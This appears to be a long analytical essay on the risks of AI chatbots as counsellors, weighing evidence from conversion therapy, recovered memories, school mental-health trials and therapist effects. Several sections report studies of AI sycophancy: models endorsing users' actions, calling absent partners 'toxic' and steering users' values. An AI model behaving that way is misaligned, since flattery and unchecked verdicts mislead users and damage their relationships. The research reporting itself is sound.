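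The best-known evidence that therapy could change sexual orientation came from a 2003 study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, in which 200 people reported that they had changed. Many had come to him through organisations that promoted such change, and he relied on participants' own accounts. Spitzer withdrew his conclusion in 2012 and apologised. People who had accepted a counsellor's view of how they should live had strong reasons to report success, which is much the same weakness as in therapists' ratings of clients who share their values.

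The evidence of harm is also inconclusive. Blosnich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,518 American adults from sexual minorities and found that those who had been through efforts to change their orientation had about twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts. A hostile family could lead to both the efforts and the suicidal thoughts, so the researchers adjusted for childhood abuse and neglect. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that many of the suicidal thoughts had come before the efforts, but Blosnich's team disputed this. No ethical trial could settle the question. But with almost no evidence of benefit, even a moderate chance of harm is a good reason not to offer the treatment.

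An adult who seeks conversion therapy out of religious conviction has agreed to it, though perhaps without knowing that it probably won't work. A 14-year-old whose parents arranged the sessions may not have really agreed, which is why American bans mostly cover minors. The bans apply only to licensed practitioners, not to clergy or other unlicensed people, so they probably wouldn't cover a chatbot offering the same advice.

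These bans are now in legal doubt. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered a challenge to Colorado's 2019 law from Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in the state who uses only talk therapy. Chiles said that she set no goals in advance and helped clients, including minors, to reach their own, which for some meant reducing unwanted same-sex attraction. The law forbade counselling towards that goal but allowed counsellors to support a client's exploration of their identity or a gender transition. The justices ruled eight to one that the law, as applied to Chiles, discriminated by viewpoint, so the lower courts should have used strict scrutiny. Under that test, the state must prove that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

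The justices sent the case back to the lower courts and did not strike down every state's ban, but they strongly hinted that Colorado's would fail the new test (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, argued that the state was merely holding Chiles to the same standard of care as other professionals, based on a medical consensus that the treatment is ineffective and harmful. The majority put more weight on the client's own goals. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority but noted that a ban on therapy that affirms a young person's identity would raise the same problem, and that a law neutral between viewpoints would be a harder case.

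CHLPI's *This is Not Medical Advice* (2026), a briefing from a health law centre, warns that the ruling makes it particularly hard for states to restrict talk therapies that depart from medical consensus. In June 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia still had conversion therapy bans, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *LGBTQ Youth* (2026), a list compiled by an advocacy group. The next month, Michigan agreed not to enforce its ban (Pluta, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*, 2026). Colorado's rewritten law, which took effect on 1 July, targets attempts to steer a minor towards a predetermined sexual orientation or gender identity (Ex-Gay Watch, *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). The new law is closer to the ethical argument above because it targets counsellors who decide the outcome in advance.

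Clients can also sue for malpractice, but they have to prove that the therapist breached a duty and that the breach injured them. As in trials of therapy, it will often be hard to show what caused a client's decline.

### Recovered memories

In the 1980s and 1990s, many therapists believed that depression, eating disorders and other problems often came from childhood sexual abuse that the client had completely forgotten. They searched for the memories with hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation, which Lilienfeld later listed as potentially harmful treatments.

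A typical search for buried memories began when the therapist told a client that her symptoms were common in survivors of abuse. The therapist then asked her to relax and imagine what might have happened. The more often she pictured a scene, the more vivid and familiar it became, until it felt like a memory. The therapist could call any doubts she had denial, and could take a failure to remember anything as a sign that the memory was buried especially deeply, so nothing she reported could count against the theory that she had been abused.

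Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) showed in *The Formation of False Memories* that suggestion can create a memory. They gave 24 adults short accounts of childhood events that a relative had supplied, plus an invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the invented event, fully or partly. Getting lost is far less disturbing than abuse, so the experiment shows only that the process is possible. In *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, Geraerts and colleagues (2007) studied memories of abuse and looked for independent evidence, such as another victim of the same person. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered the abuse, 37% of those who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, and none of those who had recovered the memory in therapy, although that last group was small.

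The 37% means that some people do go years without thinking about real abuse, so a therapist who dismissed every late memory would also do harm. The danger comes from searching for memories with methods that can create false ones.

Patricia Burgus, who had treatment at a Chicago hospital, came to believe that she had belonged to a satanic cult and abused her own children. In 1997 she and her family received a $10.6 million settlement. Clients like Burgus had agreed to treatment, and perhaps to exploring their past, but not to acquiring false beliefs. Most of the therapists who treated such clients were probably sincere, which made them more convincing. They spoke as if they knew what had happened decades earlier, though they could not check it any better than their clients could.

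### The values in models' advice

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested which values language models favour in 5,728 real everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, which covered careers, friendship, men's issues and women's issues. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each had to choose one option per dilemma without explaining why.

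The researchers calculated how often each value won against each of the other three, then averaged the results:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

Here R_ij is the share of dilemmas between values i and j in which the model chose the option based on i. For example, if a model chose connection in 40% of dilemmas against growth, 45% against security and 38% against achievement, the winning rate for connection would be 0.41. A rate of 0.5 means the model chose a value as often as it chose the alternatives.

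All three models favoured benevolence and connection least. They preferred exploration and growth to both connection and security, and favoured growth and achievement about equally. Security counted for more in the women's forum than in the careers forum. About 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

In Paul's dilemma, these models would probably lean towards the job. This may not be a bias, because people rarely ask strangers whether to keep a good friend. They ask about friends who borrow money and partners who lie, and in those cases the option based on connection may often be the worse one. The study did not compare the models with human advisers on the same dilemmas, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen differently. It also forced the models to choose, whereas in ordinary use a chatbot can set out both sides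 or ask about Paul's father.

### Does the advice change people's judgement?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, which had argued for each side on different occasions. Participants' judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. Many of them must have been wrong, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot has influenced them.

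People also seem to follow AI advice about their own lives, which most care about more than an imaginary runaway tram. In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had British adults discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. Their well-being improved no more than that of people who had talked to it about hobbies.

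The most detailed work on personal conflicts is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame for a quarrel. They chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

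Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a flattering or a non-flattering model over eight turns. Those who had talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts. In those two, neither a warm style nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a detectable difference.

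Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. Every group in the experiments received advice, however, so part of the gap may exist because the non-flattering replies made people readier to accept blame. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and people who were still angry then may have apologised later.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

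In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. An automated filter removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the model, or hand over important personal decisions and actions. It rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

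Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe delegation of moral judgement was rarer, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. AI counselling therefore carries the most risk per conversation.

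Users who handed over moral judgements nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "does he love me". Claude often gave one, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declaring actions right or wrong, and sometimes telling users to leave. Users seldom argued. Like the therapists who looked for buried memories, Claude made confident claims that nobody in the conversation could check, in this case about the mind and character of an absent person.

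Giving a verdict is sometimes right. Someone who asks whether being hit by their partner is abuse needs to hear that it is. Sharma and colleagues prefer replies that help users work out their own values, and cite Rogers in support. Truax's findings suggest that this approach would not be neutral either, though it would leave the user more room to disagree.

The researchers also looked for signs that these risks had led to actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted in ways that seemed out of line with their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user's moral judgement had actually become distorted. They warn that such cases may still exist, because they could count only users who expressed regret in the same conversation. The method would also miss anyone whose values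 had changed so completely that they had no regrets, a problem that also arises in the ethical argument about consent.

The study came largely from Anthropic, and a Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale even random ratings would be that close at least half the time. The rates are therefore rough, although the examples leave little doubt that such conversations happen. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk, so training on this feedback could encourage the behaviour.

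### How a chatbot can agree and steer at once

Models readily side with users, but their values still pull users in a particular direction through the way they describe a user's situation. Suppose Nadia, who talks to a chatbot every night, writes that her friend Clare has cancelled dinner for the third time and asks if she is right to feel hurt. The chatbot replies that her feelings are completely valid, that Clare is showing a lack of respect, and that Nadia deserves friends who make time for her.

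Nadia asked about her feelings, and the chatbot agreed with her. It also added a judgement of Clare's character and the idea that friends must earn their place, neither of which was in her message. She may not notice, because both came as support. The chatbot could have agreed just as warmly that three cancellations hurt, and then suggested that Clare might be having a hard time. That reply would have made Nadia more likely to ring Clare and less likely to drop her.

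Some evidence supports this account. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports an exploratory analysis in which flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than other replies did. In the Claude conversations, the model most often took over users' moral judgement by judging people's character. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to confirm that the description itself steers users, which would keep the amount of agreement the same and change only how the reply describes the other person.

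The two lines of research also tested different situations. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were on one side of a quarrel, so the model could side with them. Chen and colleagues asked the models to choose between two options, each with benefits and drawbacks, so the models' own leanings could determine the answer. Real users are often somewhere in between. A chatbot will probably agree with Paul if he has decided to stay near his father, and influence him most if he is undecided. Training a model to flatter less would not remove that influence, and might increase it if the model became more likely to contradict him.

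### The same leanings for millions

Human therapists also share some leanings, as Bergin complained, but a devout person can still choose a counsellor of the same faith. Chen and colleagues found much the same ranking of values in three models from three companies, so a user who switches chatbots may still get the same advice.

They warn that this could make people's values more alike. Models do share some leanings, at least when forced to choose, and a model's advice can shift a person's judgement for a short time. But the warning also depends on two guesses, that many small shifts add up to a lasting change in values and that the values of chatbot users as a group are becoming less varied. Nobody has shown either, and Chen and colleagues did not study users.

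A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the number of counsellors would matter. Suppose people's positions on some value have a standard deviation of 1, and so do therapists' positions. Each client moves a fraction k of the way towards their counsellor. If everyone has the same counsellor, the spread among clients shrinks to 1 − k. If each has a different therapist, it becomes

√((1 − k)² + k² + 2k(1 − k)ρ)

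where ρ is the correlation between clients' values and their therapists' before treatment. It is 0 if clients get a therapist at random and positive if they tend to choose one who shares their values. The table uses 0.5 for clients who choose.

| Counsellors | Spread if clients move a fifth of the way | Spread if clients move four-fifths of the way |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
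| Many, assigned at random | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Many, partly chosen for shared values | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When influence is weak, replacing many randomly assigned therapists with one counsellor hardly changes how much clients' values and beliefs vary. Letting clients choose a like-minded therapist preserves more variety than having many therapists does. A single counsellor makes people much more alike only if its influence is strong, which might happen if people consult it about everything for years. However, even weak influence could shift the average, because everyone moves towards the same point. With many therapists, shifts in different directions would partly cancel out.

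Sycophancy could work against convergence. A chatbot that adapts to each user resembles a therapist the user chose for having similar values, and two people who consult it about their quarrel may each become more certain of being right. Users might then stay as different as before, or grow more different, while getting on worse with each other. The studies so far support this possibility at least as well as convergence, because Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery affected people's judgement, but nobody has measured whether users' values converge.

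The two effects could also occur together, with users keeping their opinions about particular people while adopting the same general ideas about what they owe friends and family. In the calculation, everyone moves the same fraction of the distance towards the chatbot's values, so those who start furthest away move the most. If Paul comes from a community where adult children normally stay near their parents, a chatbot that leans towards growth would shift his values more than those of a colleague who already plans to move. He may also have fewer people to consult who would see the chatbot's advice as one opinion among several, especially if his friends have been asking it too.

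## Small harms when help is offered to everyone

Free chatbots reach many people who would never have seen a therapist, including some who are only mildly or briefly unhappy. Researchers have mostly tested psychotherapy on people who were ill and wanted help, so the results may not hold for this wider group. The closest precedents are courses that teach therapy skills to whole school classes. On average these courses help a little at first, but a few seem to have left pupils slightly worse off. A change that small hardly matters to one person, but across ten million users it could move tens of thousands across the threshold for a clinical problem, in either direction.

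### Why people who are well may respond differently

A person with severe depression can improve a lot, while someone who has slept badly for a week before an exam can improve only a little and will probably feel better soon anyway. If a treatment has the same side effects for both, only the first person gains much to offset them. The debriefing trials were an early warning of this problem, because most of the people treated would have recovered without treatment.

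People who go to a therapist have also chosen to go, and usually expect it to help. The therapist assesses them first and can tell them that they don't need treatment, which a teacher with thirty 12-year-olds can't do.

AI counselling shares features with both clinical therapy and classroom programmes. Users choose to open the chatbot, and Hadar Shoval's Israeli survey found that the most distressed people were the most likely to use one. But nobody assesses users first, and asking a chatbot is so easy that people bring worries they would never have taken to a therapist. The school trials are therefore only a rough guide to the effects of chatbots.

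### Mindfulness lessons for 8,376 pupils

The largest of these trials is MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence), which Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) reported in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*. It covered 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, in 84 British secondary schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, taught ten lessons in mindfulness, the practice of paying calm attention to one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings. The other half kept their usual teaching about emotions and relationships.

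A year later, the two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations in risk of depression and by 0.02 in both behaviour and well-being. The confidence intervals exclude any effect larger than 0.07. The mindfulness group did slightly worse on five of 28 other measures. Pupils in that group reported more restlessness and inattention. Just after the course, they also reported more symptoms of panic and OCD, and scored lower on mindfulness skills. A year later, their teachers saw more emotional problems in them.

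Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, looked separately at pupils who already had a high risk of mental health problems. After a year, those who had taken the lessons scored 1.47 points higher on the depression scale and 0.88 points lower on well-being than similar pupils who had not. The researchers considered these differences, about 0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations, too small to be clinically relevant. They still advised against giving this course to every pupil, and warned that it might be unsuitable for those with existing symptoms.

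Some of this may be chance. In *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, Bonell, Rose-Clarke and colleagues (2026) count nine significant results among 104 tests, when chance alone would produce about five. (Their team includes Willem Kuyken, who led MYRIAD.) But chance should produce benefits as often as harms. In the main trial, 31 measures at two time points gave six significant differences, all unfavourable to the mindfulness lessons. The measures overlap, since an anxious pupil will score higher on several, so the six results are not independent. A small, temporary harm seems somewhat more likely than no effect.

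The small negative effects seem to have been temporary. *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had gone after two years. In the larger of the trial's two cohorts, pupils who had taken the lessons had slightly better well-being than those who had not. However, because of the pandemic, the researchers reached only 42% of that cohort, and they do not rule out small effects in some groups of pupils.

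### Other school programmes

An Australian course called WISE Teens had larger effects. It taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with very intense emotions, and covered managing emotions, tolerating distress and getting on with others. The course had eight lessons adapted from a programme of 30, according to *Building Resilience in Adolescence*, its entry in the Australian trial registry (ANZCTR). *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (Harvey, White and colleagues, 2023) compared 563 pupils who took the course with 508 who had ordinary health classes. Straight after the course, the WISE Teens group was worse off by 0.22 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. Most differences had faded six months later, but the WISE Teens pupils still reported poorer relationships with their mothers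 and fathers.

The researchers could not assign pupils at random because the schools had to fit the course into their timetables. The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools* notes that they allocated pupils by year group, and that one group was significantly older. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens*, a US government assessment, gives the study the lowest of its three ratings. Pupils who practised the skills at home did better, but they may have been the ones who liked the course or were already coping well.

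*Scoping review* (Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025) examined 112 school programmes based on CBT or mindfulness. In ten (8.93%), pupils did worse than the control group on at least one measure. Five of the 15 studies with a low risk of bias reported a negative outcome, compared with two of the 75 with a high risk.

This pattern is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. If a programme has no effect and researchers test it on 16 unrelated measures, they have a one in three chance of finding a significant worsening on at least one. Careful trials often use many measures and report them all, so they could reach 33% by chance. They also tend to be larger, which makes them better at detecting a small harm if there is one. We can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

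Evidence of harm is more convincing when the outcome that worsens is the one the programme was meant to improve. In an Australian trial of CBT lessons with 3,200 pupils, anxiety and low mood had risen 0.11 standard deviations more in the CBT group than in the control group at six months. Bonell and colleagues doubt most of the evidence of harm, but they take seriously two recent English trials in which lessons explaining mental health problems increased pupils' risk of emotional difficulties a year later.

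Researchers do not yet know who is most at risk. In MYRIAD and a British trial of CBT lessons, pupils with more symptoms did worse. But in an Australian mindfulness trial, anxiety rose among boys and among pupils who had started with little depression. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* (Sweetmore, Singleton and colleagues, 2026) describes an older trial in which British family doctors wrote to patients who had harmed themselves and invited them to an appointment. The letters made no difference overall but seemed to harm patients who had hurt themselves for the first time. Subgroup findings are often due to chance, and these do not agree with one another.

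### How help could make people feel worse

Leo, an invented 15-year-old, gets nervous before class presentations. He asks a chatbot about it and learns that a racing heart and a fear of being judged are symptoms of social anxiety disorder. Over the next month he starts to notice his heart racing in shops and on the bus. He talks it over with the chatbot most evenings and asks his teacher to excuse him from the next presentation.

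*Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. Leo may be ruminating, which means going over the same feelings repeatedly without resolving them. He has also learned to notice his anxiety without learning enough about how to reduce it. Eight or ten classroom lessons may have the same result, especially for pupils who are already struggling. Some of the paper's other explanations apply only to classrooms, such as pupils feeling embarrassed in front of classmates or discovering that everyone else seems to be coping better.

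Leo may also have mistaken ordinary nerves for an illness. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed in 2023 that mental health awareness campaigns might increase the number of problems people report. Andrews and Foulkes (2026) explain in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school-based mental health interventions* that this could happen in two ways. Some people would recognise real symptoms they had kept quiet about, which is usually good. Others would overinterpret mild distress as a sign of disorder, and this can become self-fulfilling. By avoiding presentations, Leo loses the practice that would have made him less nervous.

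The evidence for this is thin. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked Australians about short descriptions of a person in difficulty. People who labelled the difficulty as depression were no more distressed than those who didn't, but for one of the descriptions they reported more days on which they couldn't carry on as normal. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether labelling caused the lost days.

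Another possibility is that nobody in the school trials got worse. Pupils who have just had lessons about emotions may describe their own more accurately, or be less ashamed to admit to them. Teachers in MYRIAD also reported more emotional problems, which seems to count against this explanation, but they knew which schools had the lessons and may have been looking harder for problems. Foulkes and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested any of these mechanisms.

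The nearest evidence for chatbots is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of ordinary British adults. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was about as small as those in the school trials and is just as hard to interpret.

### Australia's Better Access programme

Australia's Better Access scheme has subsidised sessions with psychologists and other professionals since 2006, and by 2021 one in 20 Australians was having therapy through it. Yet psychological distress and suicide did not become less common.

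Allison, Looi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing…* that deterioration may be part of the reason. In the population studies from an official evaluation, 20% to 40% of patients got worse, and those with mild symptoms were the most likely to do so. They argue that treating mild distress might weaken people's own ways of coping and their reliance on friends, and that the scheme should give longer treatment to people with severe conditions.

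This argument has a serious gap. Deterioration can explain the lack of progress only if therapy caused it, and the evaluation cannot show that because it did not compare patients with similar people who had no therapy. Allison and colleagues themselves say that untreated people would deteriorate even more often. We would also expect the pattern by severity if therapy did nothing, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average.

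The deterioration rate also depends on how much worse someone must get to be counted. The evaluation's largest study, of 86,121 episodes of care, used a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations. That is about 2 points on the questionnaire that Ines, the client with nightmares after a car crash, fills in each week, whereas the reliable change index requires 6. With a threshold that low, measurement error alone would make about 28% of people whose condition had not changed appear to have deteriorated.

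In *Population mental health improves with increasing access to treatment*, Skinner, Occhipinti and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation: therapy helped, but more people were becoming distressed. They built a mathematical model of how Australians move in and out of high distress. According to the model, the share of adults in high distress would have fallen from 14.4% in 2008 to 13.6% in 2019 if the risk of becoming distressed had stayed the same. That is about 155,000 fewer people. But the researchers took their starting estimate of how many patients recover through treatment from earlier studies, and the model doesn't allow for treatment making anyone worse. The model therefore shows only that if treatment did help, rising distress could have hidden the benefit.

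Changes in how people answer surveys could also hide a benefit. *Effect of community members' willingness to disclose a mental disorder* describes the idea that, as stigma declines, people report symptoms they would once have concealed. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* considers a related kind of inflation in survey results unlikely when trained interviewers follow a fixed script. The Australian distress figures come from a short questionnaire, so that conclusion may not apply to them.

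National figures are probably not sensitive enough to settle the dispute. If therapy reaches 5% of the population and improves their symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations more than no therapy would have, the national average improves by only 0.015 standard deviations. A harm of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

### A small shift across ten million people

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and 10% of them score above the clinical cut-off on a symptom questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. When everyone's score rises by d standard deviations, the number of extra people above the cut-off is

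extra = 10,000,000 × [Φ(d − 1.28) − Φ(−1.28)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For a worsening of 0.05, the share above the cut-off goes from 10% to about 10.9%, or roughly 90,000 more people. If everyone improves by 0.05 instead, about 85,000 fewer people are above it.

| Change in the average (standard deviations) | Extra people above the cut-off if everyone gets worse | Fewer people above the cut-off if everyone improves |
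|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.05 | 90,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.10 | 185,000 | 165,000 |

MYRIAD had more than 8,000 participants, but its confidence interval for depression still ranges from an improvement of 0.05 to a worsening of 0.06. Across ten million people, an effect in that range could mean anything from 85,000 fewer people above the cut-off to 90,000 more.

The 90,000 people who crossed the cut-off were already just below it, and each got worse by the equivalent of only 0.3 points on Ines's questionnaire, so the harm is less serious than it sounds. But the same average could conceal much more serious harm. If 5% of users got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would also worsen by 0.05 standard deviations. In that case, 500,000 people would have deteriorated by about 6 points, and around 145,000 of them would have crossed the cut-off.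 The spread of scores would widen by only about 2%, which would be easy to miss.

Bonell and colleagues use the same arithmetic to defend school programmes. They cite the Rose hypothesis, the public health principle that most cases of a disease come from the large number of people at low or moderate risk. A tiny benefit to everyone can therefore prevent more cases than a large benefit to the few at high risk. Andrews and Foulkes reply that the argument holds only if the benefit is real. In the meta-analysis both sides cite, programmes for whole classes had effects of 0.07 on depression and 0.09 on anxiety after more than a year, and both confidence intervals include zero.

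### The case for reaching everyone

Most people with mental health problems get no treatment. Skinner and colleagues cite World Health Organization surveys in 17 countries, in which an average of only 38.9% of people with severe disorders had received any treatment in the past year, and only 11% in the worst-served country. In *Do good*, a letter replying to concerns about school programmes, Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023) point out that the treatment gap is widest for young people in poorer countries, where there are few specialists. They see group programmes in schools as a cheap way to reach these young people with little stigma.

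Such programmes can work well. Foulkes and colleagues describe one in Bihar, India, in which counsellors without professional training worked with whole schools. Depressive symptoms fell substantially, and the benefit lasted two years. But the programme also reduced bullying and violence, which a chatbot can't do.

Allison and colleagues want to put severe cases first partly because therapists' time is scarce. This reason hardly applies to a chatbot, which can talk to Leo without making anyone else wait. A chatbot could therefore do a lot of good for people who are ill and have no other help, even if it does nothing for most of its users.

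In the example above, one million of the ten million users are over the clinical cut-off. If 60% of those people get no treatment, and the chatbot reduces that group's symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations, as one recent meta-analysis found for depression, everyone else could get worse by an average of about 0.025 standard deviations before the average across all users got worse. That would be 0.15 points on Ines's questionnaire. Nobody would notice the change if it were spread equally, but the same average could come from 240,000 people each getting worse by a full standard deviation, which would be much harder to accept.

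In the first case, the chatbot would do more good than harm even if the average stayed the same, because relief matters more to someone who is severely ill than a slight dip does to someone who is well. Leaving ill people without help is also harmful, since people in the control groups of therapy trials deteriorated more often than those in treatment.

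## One counsellor in place of many

If the clients of thousands of therapists all moved to one chatbot of average quality, the expected number of people harmed would stay the same. The actual number would be far less certain, because the chatbot's faults would reach every client, while good and bad therapists partly balance each other out. Second opinions would also be less useful, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But a company can correct one chatbot for everyone within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

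### How much therapists differ

Saxon, Barkham and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration*, compared 85 counsellors and clinical psychologists in British primary care. Their 6,405 patients had completed treatment and filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, before and after it. The share of patients who got worse ranged from 0% for some therapists to 15.4% for another. After allowing for patients' age, employment, initial symptoms and thoughts of self-harm, the researchers estimated that differences between therapists explained 10.1% of the remaining variation in whether patients got worse, a figure known as the therapist effect.

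The therapist effect measures how much therapists differed in their patients' deterioration, so it would have been zero if all 85 had been equally harmful. It does not mean that therapists caused 10% of the deterioration, or that one patient in ten got worse because of their therapist.

The study also set a very low threshold for deterioration, counting patients as worse if their score rose by more than one point. The usual threshold on this questionnaire is five points, but only 67 patients crossed it and 44 of the therapists had no such patient, which left too few cases for the statistical model. By the five-point threshold, the share of each therapist's patients who got worse ranged from 0% to 7.1%.

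Luck makes therapists look more different than they are. A rate of 15.4% is what a therapist with 13 patients, the smallest caseload in the study, would have if two of them got worse. Only four therapists were significantly worse than average, with rates between 11.8% and 14.9%, and only one was significantly better. The average caseload was about 75. If all the therapists had the same true rate of 5%, luck alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The actual figure was 4.1, so the spread that is not due to luck is roughly

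√(4.1² − 2.5²) ≈ 3.2 points

The therapist effect of 10.1% implies a similar spread, of about 3 points. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 4.9% to 17.8%, which corresponds to a spread of between 2 and 4 points.

Even a small therapist effect can matter a lot to patients. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) found a therapist effect of only 5.8% on depression scores among 61 therapists. Yet 64% of patients recovered with the eight therapists who were significantly better than average, compared with 26% with the ten who were significantly worse. Some of that gap is due to luck, because the researchers sorted the therapists by the same results they then compared.

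Estimates of the therapist effect ranged from 0.2% to 29%, with an average of 5%, in the 20 studies covered by *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019). Many of the studies had too few therapists for a reliable estimate, and they differed in their statistical methods and in which patient characteristics they allowed for. A therapist who gets the hardest cases will look worse than colleagues if the questionnaires do not capture what makes those cases hard. Estimates also vary by setting. *Therapist effects vary significantly across psychological treatment care sectors* (Firth, Saxon and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to 466 British therapists and estimated an effect of 8.4% in primary care but only 1.1% in workplace counselling.

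Therapists may also differ less when they all follow the same manual, so human therapy could become more uniform without AI. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a Dutch trial, the therapist effect was 2% to 6% in a highly structured form of CBT and 10% to 16% in a more flexible therapy. However, the difference was significant on only one of three measures, and therapists had an average of four patients each.

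### The same expected harm, with less certainty

Suppose that therapists' deterioration rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that ten million people need counselling. If 85 randomly chosen therapists shared these people equally (an absurd caseload, but it keeps the numbers simple), their combined rate would vary by

3 / √85 ≈ 0.33 points

That means 500,000 people would get worse, give or take about 33,000. If one randomly chosen therapist saw all ten million, the rate would vary by the full 3 points, and the number would be 500,000, give or take 300,000. The table also includes a case closer to the real market, in which three chatbots have 60%, 25% and 15% of the users and their faults are unrelated.

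| Who counsels the ten million | Spread of the combined rate | People who get worse |
|---|---|---|
| 85 therapists with equal caseloads | 0.3 points | 500,000 ± 33,000 |
| Three chatbots with unequal shares | 2 points | 500,000 ± 200,000 |
| One counsellor | 3 points | 500,000 ± 300,000 |

The expected harm is the same in every row. As long as nobody knows in advance which counsellors are good, each client has a 5% risk, whether the counsellor is one of many or the only one. With a single counsellor, though, clients do well or badly together.

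The ranges in the table are symmetrical, but real deterioration rates cannot fall below zero, so a perfect counsellor would spare 500,000 people while a bad one could harm many more. If therapists' rates follow the lopsided distribution implied by Saxon and colleagues' model of deterioration, about one therapist in 40 has a rate of 13% or more. If a counsellor with a rate that high treated everyone, at least 1.3 million people would get worse, and a health service that had planned for half a million would struggle to treat them.

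At 75 clients each, ten million people would need more than 130,000 therapists. If those therapists' faults were unrelated, the uncertainty in the total would shrink to fewer than 1,000 people. But therapists train in the same methods and read the same books, and both debriefing and the search for buried memories spread widely through the profession. If fashions like these raised or lowered every therapist's rate by 1 percentage point, the total would vary by about 100,000 people, however many therapists there were. Errors in human therapy are therefore correlated too, though to a lesser degree than with a single chatbot.

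The spread between therapists may also not apply to chatbots. The models Weilnhammer and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they wrote something concerning, so the spread between chatbots could be larger than 3 points. Nobody has measured deterioration among users of enough chatbots to know whether it is.

### Second opinions

A client who doubts a counsellor's advice can ask another one. If each of two counsellors fails 20% of clients and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only 4%. If their failures have a correlation of r, the share is

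both fail = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

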